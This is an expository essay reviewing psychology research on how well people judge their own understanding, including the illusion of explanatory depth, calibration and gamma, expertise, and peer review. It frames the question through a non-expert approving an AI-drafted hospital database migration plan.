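# Can people tell whether they understand a technical plan? Self-judged understanding and the oversight of more capable AI systems

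## What does it mean to understand a plan, and how is a judgement of one's own understanding scored?

Human oversight of an AI system is an arrangement in which a person, the overseer, can approve, correct or reject what the system proposes. Often the system proposes a plan, which is a sequence of actions together with the reasons for expecting it to reach a goal. The overseer reads the plan and judges whether they understand it. Their approval rests on this judgement, which is seldom tested. Psychologists study such judgements as part of metacognition, which covers what people believe about their own knowledge, and have developed ways of scoring them. The accuracy of the judgement matters more as AI systems improve, because an overseer who knows less than the system cannot check the plan by redoing the work. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let people supervise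 systems that outperform them at the task.

### A plan to move a hospital's records

Suppose a hospital wants to move its patient records from an old database to a new one, and an AI system draws up the plan. First, a program copies every record out of the old database. Next, it converts the copies to the new database's format. Then it loads them and checks that the number loaded matches the number copied. Finally, the staff switch to the new database over one weekend, and the old one stays readable for thirty days in case something goes wrong. An administrator with no training in databases has to approve the plan. She reads it twice. Each step seems to follow from the one before, and she feels that the plan makes sense, so she signs it.

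Whether she understood the plan depends on what "understood" means. For example, the conversion step turns allergies that doctors typed as free text in the old database into codes from a fixed list in the new one. The software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions reads only the codes.

- **Recalling the steps.** She can say that conversion comes after copying and before loading.
- **Knowing what a step is for.** She can say that the new software needs records in its own format, and that the drug warnings depend on it.
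- **Knowing the mechanism.** She can say that the program compares each typed entry with a list of known phrasings and writes the matching code, and that any entry without a match goes into a general notes field.
- **Predicting failures.** She can say what happens to a patient whose doctor once typed "pen. gives rash", a phrasing missing from the list. The entry goes into the notes, and the next doctor to prescribe penicillin sees no warning. The count of records still comes out right, because no record has gone missing.

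The gap between knowing what something is for and knowing how it works is easy to overlook. In *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld distinguish understanding functions and goals from understanding parts and causal processes. In an example they take from Daniel Dennett, someone who recognises an unfamiliar object as an alarm clock can predict, without any physics, that pressing certain buttons now will lead to a noise some hours later. They assume that the object is designed as an alarm clock and works properly. That assumption is a problem for an overseer. An administrator who knows only what conversion is for will predict its results correctly as long as it works, but the hospital wants her approval mainly because of the cases where it does not.

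Knowing the purpose is still very useful. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld point out that a causal process by itself provides no standard for judging it, whereas anyone who knows that the clock is meant to wake its owner can ask whether it does so well. The administrator needs to know what the allergy codes are for to see that losing one is worse than losing a fax number.

So to oversee the plan, she needs to understand its purpose and predict its failures. She hardly needs to recall the plan, since the document is on her desk. Understanding the mechanism matters mostly because it is the usual way to predict failures, and one could object that she could instead work from a checklist of what went wrong in earlier migrations.

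*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment that helps to judge this objection. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other computes it from Newton's law, ignoring air friction, and gets 76%. The table is more accurate on the test but has no answer for a time that nobody measured. Similarly, a checklist may well serve the administrator better than a half-learned theory of databases in a routine migration, but for a kind of plan that nobody at the hospital has seen before, she needs to understand the mechanism or get help from someone who does.

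Understanding a plan means being able to explain why it should work, predict what happens when a step changes or fails, and notice flaws that matter.

### Understanding and the feeling of it

This definition treats understanding as an ability, as several philosophers do. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) follows Wittgenstein in denying that understanding is a sensation or an experience. People show that they understand something by controlling or repairing it, predicting how it will behave, or explaining it. For Ylikoski, explaining something means answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Each of these abilities comes in degrees, so it is usually better to ask what a person has understood than whether they have understood.

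The sense of understanding is the feeling that one understands, as distinct from the ability itself. Ylikoski calls this feeling a fallible indicator, since a person can have either the feeling or the ability without the other. Philosophers of science distrusted the feeling long before psychologists measured it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) traces the worry to Carl Hempel, who warned that an explanation can resolve someone's perplexity and still be scientifically worthless, and it gives conspiracy theorists as an example. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

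Ylikoski, drawing on the psychologist Frank Keil, describes the feeling of understanding as a useful stopping device. Understanding almost anything completely would take far too long, so people need some signal that they know enough to proceed. The administrator, for example, stops asking questions when she gets this signal. But the feeling can also mislead people, and Keil named one such error the illusion of explanatory depth, which is the tendency to rate one's grasp of how something works higher before trying to explain it than after.

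Having a correct explanation is not enough for understanding either. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, holds that one must also grasp the explanation. Alison Hills, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, notes that a person can accept on someone else's word that one thing is true because of another, and have only a dim sense of how the two connect. For example, the administrator can repeat that conversion is necessary because the formats differ, but be unable to infer anything from it.

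Other philosophers think that understanding passes between people more easily than this. If a colleague arrives late and says "traffic", the listener seems to understand why at once. Stephen Grimm, who uses this example, thinks this transfer depends on whether the listener already has the right concepts. The disagreement is perhaps smaller than it looks, at least for oversight. The administrator has run rotas for years, so she has the concepts she needs to understand the weekend switch-over, but she lacks those for the conversion. She may therefore come away from the same document understanding the switch-over but not the conversion, even though both parts may read equally smoothly.

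Ylikoski describes a related confusion among scientists, who can mistake understanding a theory for understanding the phenomenon it is about. The administrator can likewise follow the text of the proposal well but know very little about the databases.

Some accounts hold that understanding consists in abilities. Chen and colleagues contrast these with "model-based" accounts, on which understanding consists in having the right internal representation and a good test score is only indirect evidence of it. The choice between them mostly doesn't matter for oversight, because on both accounts a test of what the administrator can do is evidence of whether she understands, and her feeling that she understands doesn't settle the question.

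### Calibration and resolution

To score a person's judgement of her own understanding, an evaluator can ask her, for each part of the plan, to estimate the probability that she will answer a question about it correctly, and then ask the question. The method comes from research on memory, in which people study word pairs such as "ocean–tree" and rate their chances of recalling the second word when they later see the first.

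Comparing a person's ratings of her understanding with her performance gives two scores, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely the level of her ratings matches the level of her performance. *Measuring Memory and Metamemory* (Spellman, Bloomfield and Bjork, 2008) defines it strictly, so that a perfectly calibrated person gets right none of the items she rated at 0, 20% of those she rated at 20, and so on. Researchers often use a looser version and compare the average rating with the overall score. Resolution is how well her ratings separate the parts she understands better from the parts she understands worse, however high or low the ratings are overall.

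The usual measure of resolution is the Goodman-Kruskal gamma. Take any two parts of the plan, one that she answered correctly and one that she got wrong. If she gave the higher rating to the part she got right, count the pair under C, for concordant. If she gave the higher rating to the part she got wrong, count it under D, for discordant. Then

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

Pairs of questions with equal ratings or the same result are ties and are not counted. Gamma ranges from −1, when all the remaining pairs are in the wrong order, to +1, when they are all in the right order.

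Gamma is easier to read as a share of pairs. Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, show that gamma equals 2V − 1, where V is the proportion of untied pairs in the right order, C / (C + D). Since V = (1 + gamma) / 2, a gamma of 0.27 gives V = 0.635, which means the person orders about 64 of every 100 untied pairs correctly. Guessing would give a gamma of zero, or 50 correct pairs, so the person does better than chance by about 14 pairs in 100.

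A person can score perfectly on either calibration or resolution and still score badly on the other. In the invented figures below, two administrators answer one question on each step and get the same two questions right.

| Step of the plan | Answer | Modest administrator's rating | Confident administrator's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the records | right | 35% | 95% |
| Convert the format | wrong | 45% | 80% |
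| Load and count | wrong | 55% | 85% |
| Switch the staff over | right | 65% | 100% |
| **Average** | **50% right** | **50%** | **90%** |
| **Gamma** | | **0** (C = 2, D = 2) | **+1** (C = 4, D = 0) |

The modest administrator's average rating is exactly right, but she can't tell which steps she misunderstands. If the hospital's database engineer has time to go through two steps with her, and she picks the two she rated lowest, she spends half of that time on a step she already understood. The confident administrator would pick the right two, but with an average rating of 80%, she may see no reason to call the engineer. A supervisor who knew she was overconfident could correct for it by subtracting forty points from each of her ratings. A similar correction wouldn't help the modest administrator, because her ratings don't distinguish the steps she understands from the ones she doesn't.

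(The modest administrator is calibrated only in the looser sense. In the strict sense, somebody whose ratings vary and are all accurate must have some resolution. The strict case of good calibration without resolution is a person who rates every step at 50% and gets half of them right, and for her gamma has no value at all, since every pair is tied.)

Gamma can fall below 1 even when someone's self-knowledge is perfect, which matters when comparing people or studies. Spellman and colleagues imagine someone with sixty items, ten at each of six levels of probability from 0 to 100%, who rates every one accurately. Some items rated at 20% will still come out right and some rated at 80% will come out wrong. When each right item is paired with each wrong one, the right item has the higher rating in 760 pairs and the lower rating in 60, which gives a gamma of about 0.85 (the chapter prints .84).

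Coarse rating scales also tend to push gamma up. In an invented data set of fifty items, Higham and Higham get a gamma of 0.904 when they sort the ratings into ten bins, 0.915 with five and 0.932 with two, because merging bins turns some of the counted pairs into ties. Researchers also commonly assume that measures of resolution do not depend on how well people did on the task. Vuorre and Metcalfe stress that this must hold if the measures are to show how self-judgement relates to performance. Comparisons between beginners and experts rely heavily on this assumption, because the two groups differ in performance almost by definition.

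### Three kinds of overconfidence

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) use a ten-question quiz to illustrate three different errors that researchers have called "overconfidence".

Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, as when a student believes he got five questions right but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high among others, as when a student thinks her score is the best in the class but half the class beat it. Overprecision is being too certain. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above five, the students were too sure, even though those twenty underestimated their scores.

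An administrator can commit one of these errors without the others. She might expect to get seven out of ten questions about the migration right, get four right, and still correctly rank herself below most of the hospital's managers. When she decides whether to approve the migration, overestimation and overprecision are the harmful errors. Her rank matters mainly when the hospital is choosing who should sign.

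Moore and Healy observe that the common method of asking people how sure they are of each answer cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure that an answer is right is both. They recommend also asking people to estimate their score over a whole set of questions.

Their theory also explains how people can overestimate themselves without being vain. People have only an imperfect impression of how well they did, so a sensible person combines it with what they expected beforehand. Someone who expected to score five out of ten, and whose impression suggests two, will settle on a figure in between. If the true score is two, that figure is too high. In the same way, an administrator who is used to plans she can follow would overestimate how well she understands one that is harder than it looks.

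### From the plan to the signature

Between the AI system's plan and the administrator's approval there are two further links:

plan → explanation → overseer's belief → approval

The plan may contain a flaw, and the explanation may omit it, for instance by describing the conversion without mentioning the notes field. Even if the explanation is complete, the administrator may read it and still believe that every allergy will arrive as a code.

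The administrator's judgement of her own understanding enters at the last arrow. She believes that the records will arrive intact, and she acts on that belief without calling the engineer because she also thinks she understands why they will. Her feeling of understanding affects the arrow before as well, because it determines when she stops asking questions. If she feels lost, she asks for another explanation and her belief may improve, but if everything seems to make sense, she never asks the question that would have exposed the missing allergy codes. Her signature looks the same on a faulty plan as on a sound one, and how useful it is to the hospital depends on how often she would have refused to sign.

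## How accurately do people judge their own understanding?

The administrator signed because the plan made sense to her. Psychologists have tested how reliable that feeling is in two kinds of experiment, one about how everyday things work and one about texts that people have just read. Her situation resembles both, since she reads a document to judge a mechanism. In the experiments on mechanisms, people mostly overrate their understanding, and in those on texts, their ratings have poor resolution.

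### Rating, explaining and rating again

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the best-known experiments on how well people judge their understanding of mechanisms, and later researchers have mostly adapted their procedure. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) and *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) describe the original procedure.

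1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, on which 1 stood for a shallow understanding and 7 for an expert's.
2. They rated how well they understood each of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these work, with each step causing the next, and then rated their understanding again.
4. They answered a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could answer, and rated themselves once more. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, for example, asked how pulling the handle of a manual air pump makes air enter the chamber.
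5. They read an expert's explanation. Then they rated how well they had understood the thing before reading it, and how well they understood it now.

The ratings fell after people tried to explain. Other researchers later calculated from two of the original studies that the drop was 0.49 standard deviations, a figure that Gaviria and Corredor used to set their sample size. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating after explaining would have been at about the 31st percentile of the ratings before. So the typical participant became somewhat less confident that they understood zippers, but did not conclude that they knew nothing. The ratings also fell, though by less, when Rozenblit and Keil warned people beforehand that they would be tested, according to a passage of theirs that the blog Skeptophilia quotes.

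Rozenblit and Keil also ran similar experiments on knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), stories (such as the plots of films) and procedures (such as cooking pasta). In Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's summary, the drop in ratings was much smaller for facts and stories, and there was no drop for procedures. This counts against the explanations that people were simply boasting or that they lower any rating when asked a second time, since either should have produced a drop for procedures too.

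A migration plan reads much like a recipe, with steps to copy, convert, load and switch over. The administrator can probably judge fairly well whether she could recite those steps. But the hospital needs to know whether she understands how the conversion works, and people overrate that kind of knowledge. She can't tell from the plan's layout that reciting the steps and understanding the conversion are different.

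Later researchers found the illusion beyond household devices. Zeveney and Marsh's *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field* reports it for mental disorders, and Mills and Keil's *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (2004) tests for it in schoolchildren. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked people to explain in detail how a public policy would work. Afterwards, participants rated their own understanding lower and held more moderate opinions. Neither change occurred when people instead listed their reasons for favouring the policy. Crawford and Ruscio later tried three times to reproduce the moderation and failed. The administrator could likewise give excellent reasons for the migration, such as the age of the old database, without having to think about how the conversion works.

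These studies compare what people say about themselves at one time with what they say later, but testing what they know is more direct. *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty* describes an international survey in which over 70% of respondents first said they could explain climate change. When the researchers then offered three definitions and three explanations, about 41% could identify the ones scientists most widely accept. For poverty, over 60% said they could explain it and 47% identified the accepted answers. The gap was much smaller for healthy nutrition, at over 70% and at least 63%. The survey probably understates how many people claimed too much, because recognising an explanation is easier than producing one and people can guess some answers correctly. It also suggests that the size of the bias depends heavily on the topic.

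### Why mechanisms seem clearer than they are

Two of Rozenblit and Keil's proposals, as summarised in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), are that people attend to the visible parts of a device and neglect the hidden ones, and that they mistake knowing what an object does for knowing how it works. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's distinction between function and mechanism would lead us to expect the second mistake. Ordinary language encourages it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" They want to know what to press, and an explanation of short-range radio waves wouldn't help. The paper suggests that people rating their understanding may similarly answer an easy question about use instead of a hard one about parts.

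People also tend to assume that if they understand what they can observe, they understand what lies underneath. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes this about natural phenomena. Suppose someone shows the administrator ten patients' records in the new database, with every allergy in the right place. After seeing the conversion succeed ten times, she may well feel that she knows how it works, but none of those records had an entry that was missing from the list of phrasings.

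Familiarity can produce the same feeling. Rebecca Lawson asked people to draw a bicycle, and many drew machines that could not work. The website Meaningness reproduces one by someone who rides most days. Its chain runs around both wheels, and its frame holds the front wheel rigid, so the rider could not steer. They would have had little trouble with a bicycle in front of them. Lawson's explanation is that people don't need to remember what they can find by looking. This works well for bicycles, whose parts are visible, but the administrator has seen only the screens of the old database, despite using it every working day for years.

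Other people's knowledge can also make us feel that we understand something. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, describes an experiment by Sloman and Rabb in which people read about made-up phenomena. People said they understood a phenomenon better if they had read that scientists understood it and that the explanation was easy to access. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends the point to whatever people can look up with a search engine or ask an AI. By the same logic, the administrator could feel better informed because a database engineer works down the corridor, even if she has never spoken to him.

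People also discover some of these errors much sooner than others. Someone who can't cook pasta finds out when they try. But a person can use zippers for sixty years without having to explain how the teeth lock together, so a wrong idea of the mechanism can go uncorrected. This would explain why people judged their grasp of procedures so much more accurately.

The evidence is weaker that people overrate their understanding of things they feel they ought to know. In earlier work, Gaviria and Corredor had found a larger illusion for topics on which knowledge was more socially desirable. But when they had 255 students rate their understanding of events in their country's history in a 2024 study, desirability had no direct effect. Having to hold patterns of dots in memory during the ratings had no direct effect either. An exploratory analysis found a larger illusion among students who did badly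 on the memory tasks, but the researchers had not set out to test this, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Did people misread the question?

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that much of the illusion came from the wording of the first question. When Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood a zipper, people could reasonably have thought the question was about what zippers are for and how they behave. They then had to explain the physical mechanism, so they naturally based their second rating on that. If this is right, people were answering a different question the second time and need not have changed their opinion of their own knowledge.

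To test this, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked some of 83 undergraduates how well they generally understood a list of devices, and asked the others specifically about the devices' physical and mechanical workings. Two of the devices, a zipper and a manual air pump, then had to be explained. The specific question reduced the drop by 0.60 standard deviations. It removed the illusion for the pump and shrank it for the zipper. (The pooled analysis seems to count each student twice, once per device, which makes it look more certain than it is, but the reduction also appears for each device on its own.)

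The researchers also suspected that people know more than their first explanations reveal, so they had some students compare the device with similar objects before explaining it, which should have brought out its structure. These students' explanations were still as shallow, and their ratings of their own understanding fell further, so they seem to have lacked the knowledge.

Misreading seems to be only part of the explanation. According to Wilson, Rozenblit and Keil's training used pictures to show what an explanation of a crossbow looks like at levels 1, 4 and 7, so their participants had at least seen what the scale measured. In their second experiment, Meyers and colleagues went further and told people before both ratings to consider whether they could state exactly how each step causes the next, from start to finish. The rating for the device that people explained still fell by 0.36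 points, compared with 0.39 in the first experiment, which lacked this instruction.

The difference between misjudging one's own understanding and just answering another question matters a good deal for a theory of self-knowledge, but less for a hospital. When the director asks the administrator whether she understands the plan, she may say yes and truthfully mean that she knows what every step is for. The director takes her to mean that she would have noticed a problem with the allergies. The faulty plan then goes ahead, even though neither was wrong about their own mind.

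### Explaining one thing lowers the ratings for others

Meyers and colleagues doubted the usual account that ratings drop only because explaining a device, such as a zipper, exposes gaps in people's knowledge of that device. In their first experiment, 240 people recruited online rated their understanding of six devices, explained one of them and then rated all six again. The average rating fell from 3.99 to 3.60 for the explained device and from 3.99 to 3.45 for the other five.

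That experiment had no comparison group, so the next two added one, in which people copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. Besides devices, the third experiment covered natural phenomena, such as how snow forms, and political questions, such as how trade with China affects the average American.

| What people re-rated | First rating | Second rating | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
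| **Second experiment** | | | |
| The device they had explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| The five they had not explained | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| All six, after copying the text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| **Third experiment** | | | |
| The thing they had explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| The five they had not explained | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| All six, after copying the text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

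People who copied out the bedroom lowered their ratings too. Compared with that group's ratings, ratings for the explained device fell by 0.17 points more in the second experiment and only 0.06 more in the third, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings for the other five fell by about a quarter of a point more than in the copying group. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining lowers ratings more for things people haven't explained, because the pattern varied from item to item. But the figures undermine the idea that people lower a rating mainly because they have just discovered a gap in their knowledge of that item.

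Fewer people finished the explaining task than the copying task (119 against 145 in the third experiment). Those who finished explaining may have been more reflective, and so readier to doubt themselves. Meyers and colleagues reply that, if so, the effects should have been larger in the third experiment, where the imbalance was greater, but they were smaller.

Wilson found much the same with a different design, in which people explained six devices and then re-rated their understanding of twelve. Ratings fell further for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones, and part of the drop remained a week later, even for devices the participants hadn't seen before. In an unpublished study cited by Meyers and colleagues, Roeder and Nelson found that explaining how to boil an egg could lower people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things. Most people can explain how to boil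 an egg, so a failure to explain is unlikely to be the cause. Writing any explanation may make people stricter about what counts as understanding.

Some of the drop depends on the explanation itself. According to Wilson, earlier work in the same laboratory showed that the number of causal links in an explanation, and how complete it seemed, predicted how far the rating fell. In Meyers and colleagues' third experiment, people who explained how a speedometer works or how snow forms afterward rated their understanding of that topic higher and their understanding of everything else lower.

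Wilson mentions another rival explanation, regression to the mean, which is the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones. Someone who happens to give a 7 will probably give a lower rating next time, just as someone who happens to give a 1 will probably give a higher one. Regression alone should therefore leave the average unchanged unless the experimenter picks out items with high ratings, so it has trouble explaining a fall in the average. A better candidate for the drop in the copying group is people's known tendency to rate themselves a little higher the first time they are asked than on later occasions, even with no experiment in between.

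Even if explaining caused the whole drop, this would not show that the second rating was more accurate. Meyers and colleagues make this point using the finding that the average of someone's two guesses tends to be more accurate than either guess alone, so the truth may well lie between the ratings. Finding out requires comparing both ratings with what the person can do. The two invented administrators from the earlier table each got half the questions right. If explaining the conversion made each of them take fifteen points off every step, the confident one's average would fall from 90% to 75%, closer to her actual score, but the modest one's would fall from 50%, which was exactly right, to 35%. Because every step would drop by the same amount, neither would be any better at saying which steps she had misunderstood.

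### Telling one's good understanding from one's bad

Research on reading measures that last ability. In the standard design, people read several short texts, rate how well they understood each one, and then answer questions about all of them. The experimenter calculates a gamma from each person's ratings and test scores, then averages the gammas across participants. These averages tend to be near 0.25 to 0.27, which corresponds to about 63 of every 100 pairs of texts ordered correctly.

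A rough calculation shows that this would help little with the migration. Suppose the administrator has misunderstood one of the four steps, and her ratings for understood and misunderstood steps follow bell curves of equal width. With a gamma of 0.27, she would give the misunderstood step her lowest rating about 39% of the time, compared with the 25% chance of finding it by picking a step at random. So if she asks the engineer to explain the step she feels least sure of, it will usually be one she already understood.

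Gammas are low partly because each text is tested with only a few questions, which gives a noisy score. Even perfect self-knowledge does not produce a gamma of 1, as Spellman and colleagues showed. But only extreme noise could hide a good sense of one's own understanding. If gamma behaved like an ordinary correlation and half of the variation in test scores were noise, correcting for that noise would raise a gamma of 0.27 only to about 0.38.

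People seem to judge their understanding poorly because they don't inspect their knowledge directly. Gaviria and Corredor, reviewing this research, write that people infer what they know from cues, such as how easily they took something in or how familiar it seems. These cues carry some information, since material that is hard to process tends to be harder to remember later. But people also use worthless cues. In one experiment, participants who were led to believe that a word's colour affected how they processed it changed their predictions of what they would remember, although the colour made no difference to their memory. When a plan is equally well written throughout, ease of reading can't help the administrator identify which step they have misunderstood.

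### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the people who do worst on a test also overestimate themselves the most. They argued that people without a skill are also unable to notice that they lack it. If that is true, the administrator's judgement is least reliable where she knows least, and the hospital should worry more about her judgement of the conversion than of the weekend rota.

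*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* attributes some of this pattern to regression to the mean, but says the amount is debated. To see how this artefact can arise, suppose that everyone who takes a test guesses that they rank at the 60th percentile, whatever their score. The lowest-scoring quarter ranks at the 12.5th percentile on average, so they overestimate themselves by 47.5 points. The top quarter ranks at the 87.5th on average, so they underestimate themselves by 27.5. This looks just like the published pattern, even though low scorers and high scorers are equally ignorant of their own rank. If everyone had guessed the 50th percentile instead, both errors would have been 37.5 points, so the larger error at the bottom comes from a general upward bias.

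Real guesses track real scores to some extent, which makes the errors smaller, but the pattern persists as long as the connection is weak. It can be weak because the test is noisy, in which case some low scorers were unlucky and their good opinion of themselves was partly justified. It can also be weak because people don't know how well they are doing, and then the pattern reflects a real lack of self-knowledge rather than just an artefact. The gap between guesses and scores can't distinguish these cases. Nor can it establish Kruger and Dunning's stronger claim, which requires evidence that low scorers are worse than high scorers at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

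The dispute is therefore mainly about whether unskilled people are especially bad at judging their own performance. People in general tend to overrate themselves and have only a weak sense of how well they did, so the hospital has reason to worry about those two faults whichever side is right.

### Bias, weak resolution or both?

Both faults hold up against the criticism, but the evidence for them differs in quality. Ratings fell by half a standard deviation in the early experiments, but this drop is a poor measure of the bias. It is too high to the extent that people lower any second rating, or lower theirs on learning that the question was about mechanism. It may also be too low, because people may still overrate themselves after lowering their rating. The small drops in Meyers and colleagues' experiments show that explaining changes people's minds only a little, so a large bias could remain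 afterward. The survey, which did use a test, found gaps ranging from under ten percentage points to around thirty. A hospital would be right to expect its administrator to overrate their understanding of mechanisms somewhat, but it has no fixed number to subtract from the rating.

The evidence for weak resolution is stronger, because experimenters compared people's judgments of their understanding with what they could actually answer. Weak resolution is also harder to correct for, as the example of the two invented administrators shows.

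## Do experts judge their understanding better in their own field?

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, whereas a hospital would probably ask its database engineer to read the migration plan too. He knows much more about conversion than the administrator does, so he will catch flaws that she can't. But the hospital also relies on him to know when he understands the plan well enough to approve it, and his knowledge of databases doesn't guarantee that he can judge this correctly.

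### Training, confidence and forgetting

In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2016) used Rozenblit and Keil's method to compare how people judged their understanding of topics they were merely familiar with ("passive expertise") and topics related to the subject they had studied at college. They found that expertise made people more confident that they could explain a wide variety of things. After writing full explanations, people were surprised by how little they could explain.

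People with more education judged their understanding of familiar topics accurately, but they too overrated their understanding of topics from their own college major. A third experiment traced this error to forgetting, since people did not realise how much detail they had lost. The engineer may similarly remember that he once understood how the old database stores free text, without noticing that he now remembers only the outline.

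These results depend on people lowering their ratings after giving an explanation, and Meyers and colleagues found that explaining almost anything lowers ratings somewhat. That effect alone wouldn't explain why educated people overrated themselves on their major but not on familiar topics. A more serious limitation is that having a chemistry degree doesn't make someone a working chemist. Someone who uses the details every week is less likely to forget them, so the finding applies best to the parts of the engineer's training that he rarely uses. Cruz (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, expects people's reasoning skills to fade in the same way if they hand complex work to language models, though she calls the evidence preliminary.

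In a better test, Yuhan Han and David Dunning quizzed experts and non-experts on climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and recorded how confident people were in each answer. The John Templeton Foundation reports that the experts were less overconfident on average. Han and Dunning also found that the experts were more confident than non-experts when they were right, but also at least as confident when they were wrong. On a standard measure, the experts' resolution was about as low as the non-experts'. So the engineer's average confidence probably matches his accuracy better than the administrator's does, but he may sound just as sure as the administrator about a step he has misunderstood.

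A little training can make people worse at judging what they understand. *Learning More Than You Can Know*, a study by Stav Atir and colleagues, measured how often students claimed to know terms that the researchers had made up. According to INFORMS's *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do*, students claimed 56% more knowledge of invented financial jargon after a semester of introductory finance, while students on an unrelated course claimed 8% more. The researchers attribute this to the course making students feel more expert and giving them a rough framework into which a plausible but wrong meaning would fit. A hospital administrator who takes a short database course will therefore probably understand more of the plan, but she won't necessarily be better at noticing what she doesn't understand.

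### Mathematicians checking proofs

Overseers have to judge somebody else's reasoning, which is a different task from explaining a familiar device. Mathematicians do this when they check a proof, where each line is supposed to follow from earlier lines or known results. A proof should be easier to check than a migration plan, because a reader with the right background doesn't need facts about a particular hospital.

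Annie and John Selden (2003) gave eight mathematics undergraduates four student-written arguments for the claim that if the square of a whole number is a multiple of 3, then so is the number. Only one of the arguments was a proof. At first 46% of the students' judgements were correct, about the rate expected from guessing, but this rose to 81% by the end of the interview, after questions had led them to re-examine the arguments. The sample is tiny, but the improvement suggests that the students could have found many of the flaws at the start and had stopped looking too soon. Their descriptions of how they read proofs were also a poor guide to how well they checked them.

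Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock (2012) tracked the eye movements of 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians as they checked short arguments. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time looking at formulas. The mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests they were trying to work out why one line followed from another. An administrator who reads "convert, then load" and moves on is reading more like the undergraduates. An experienced engineer would stop between the two steps and ask what the conversion does with an entry it can't match.

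Even so, the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether a short argument was valid. Inglis, Alcock and two colleagues followed up in 2013 by asking 109 research mathematicians to judge a single argument from undergraduate calculus. About a quarter accepted it and the rest rejected it. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

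It would be natural to conclude that the mathematicians who accepted the argument had missed a flaw. But when the researchers showed them a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, most did not change their minds. They seem to have had a different standard for how much an author may leave unsaid. The same could happen at the hospital. Two engineers may both know that unmatched allergies go into a notes field, and one may approve the plan because doctors are supposed to read the notes. Their disagreement would be about acceptable risk, and neither would have misjudged his own understanding. (A computer can check a proof line by line if someone writes it in a formal language, but nobody can do the same for what doctors are supposed to read.)

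The study also can't show how well calibrated the mathematicians were, because there was no agreed answer to compare their confidence with. To measure how many flaws experts miss, researchers need material whose flaws are already known.

### Reviewers and planted errors

Fiona Godlee and colleagues (1998) ran this kind of test on reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. They introduced eight weaknesses into a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a review commented on two of the eight weaknesses on average. Only 10% found four or more, and 16% found none.

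Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger experiment with 607 of the journal's reviewers, who received three papers one after another. Each paper contained nine major errors and five minor ones. On the first paper, reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the major errors, or 29%. Some then received training, in person or from a self-study package, but it had little effect. The averages for the next two papers were 2.71 and 3.0.

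If two reviewers each catch 29% of the major errors, and they miss errors independently, together they will still miss about half. In practice they would miss more, because some errors are harder for everyone to see. The most commonly reported error was biased randomisation, meaning that patients were not assigned to treatments properly at random. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

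These figures probably understate somewhat how well reviewers can spot errors. A reviewer who finds one fatal error may not bother to list the rest, and reviewing is usually unpaid work that people fit in around their jobs. The engineer has more at stake and may spend longer on the plan. But the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection found fewer errors, and stopping after one fatal flaw can't explain why they missed so many.

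Neither experiment recorded how well reviewers thought they had understood the paper, so the results don't measure calibration. They do show how often trained people miss important flaws, and noticing such flaws is part of understanding a plan. An engineer who performed like an average reviewer would miss most of the serious flaws in a migration plan.

### Do scientists have illusions of understanding?

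In 2026 Richard Shiffrin, Stephen Stigler and Frank Keil argued in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that most scientists believe they understand more than they do, even about their own models. Much of the essay concerns the gap between predicting something and understanding it. In the 1690s, for example, Isaac Newton was asked which of three dice outcomes was the most likely:

- at least one six when throwing 6 dice
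- at least two sixes when throwing 12 dice
- at least three sixes when throwing 18 dice

Newton correctly calculated that the first is the most likely. The chances are about 67%, 62% and 60%. He also explained in words, roughly, that a player who needs two sixes may often throw one and win nothing. This explanation was flawed, because it would apply equally to loaded dice, and the order can reverse with those. If each die came up six a quarter of the time, the chances would be about 82%, 84% and 86%.

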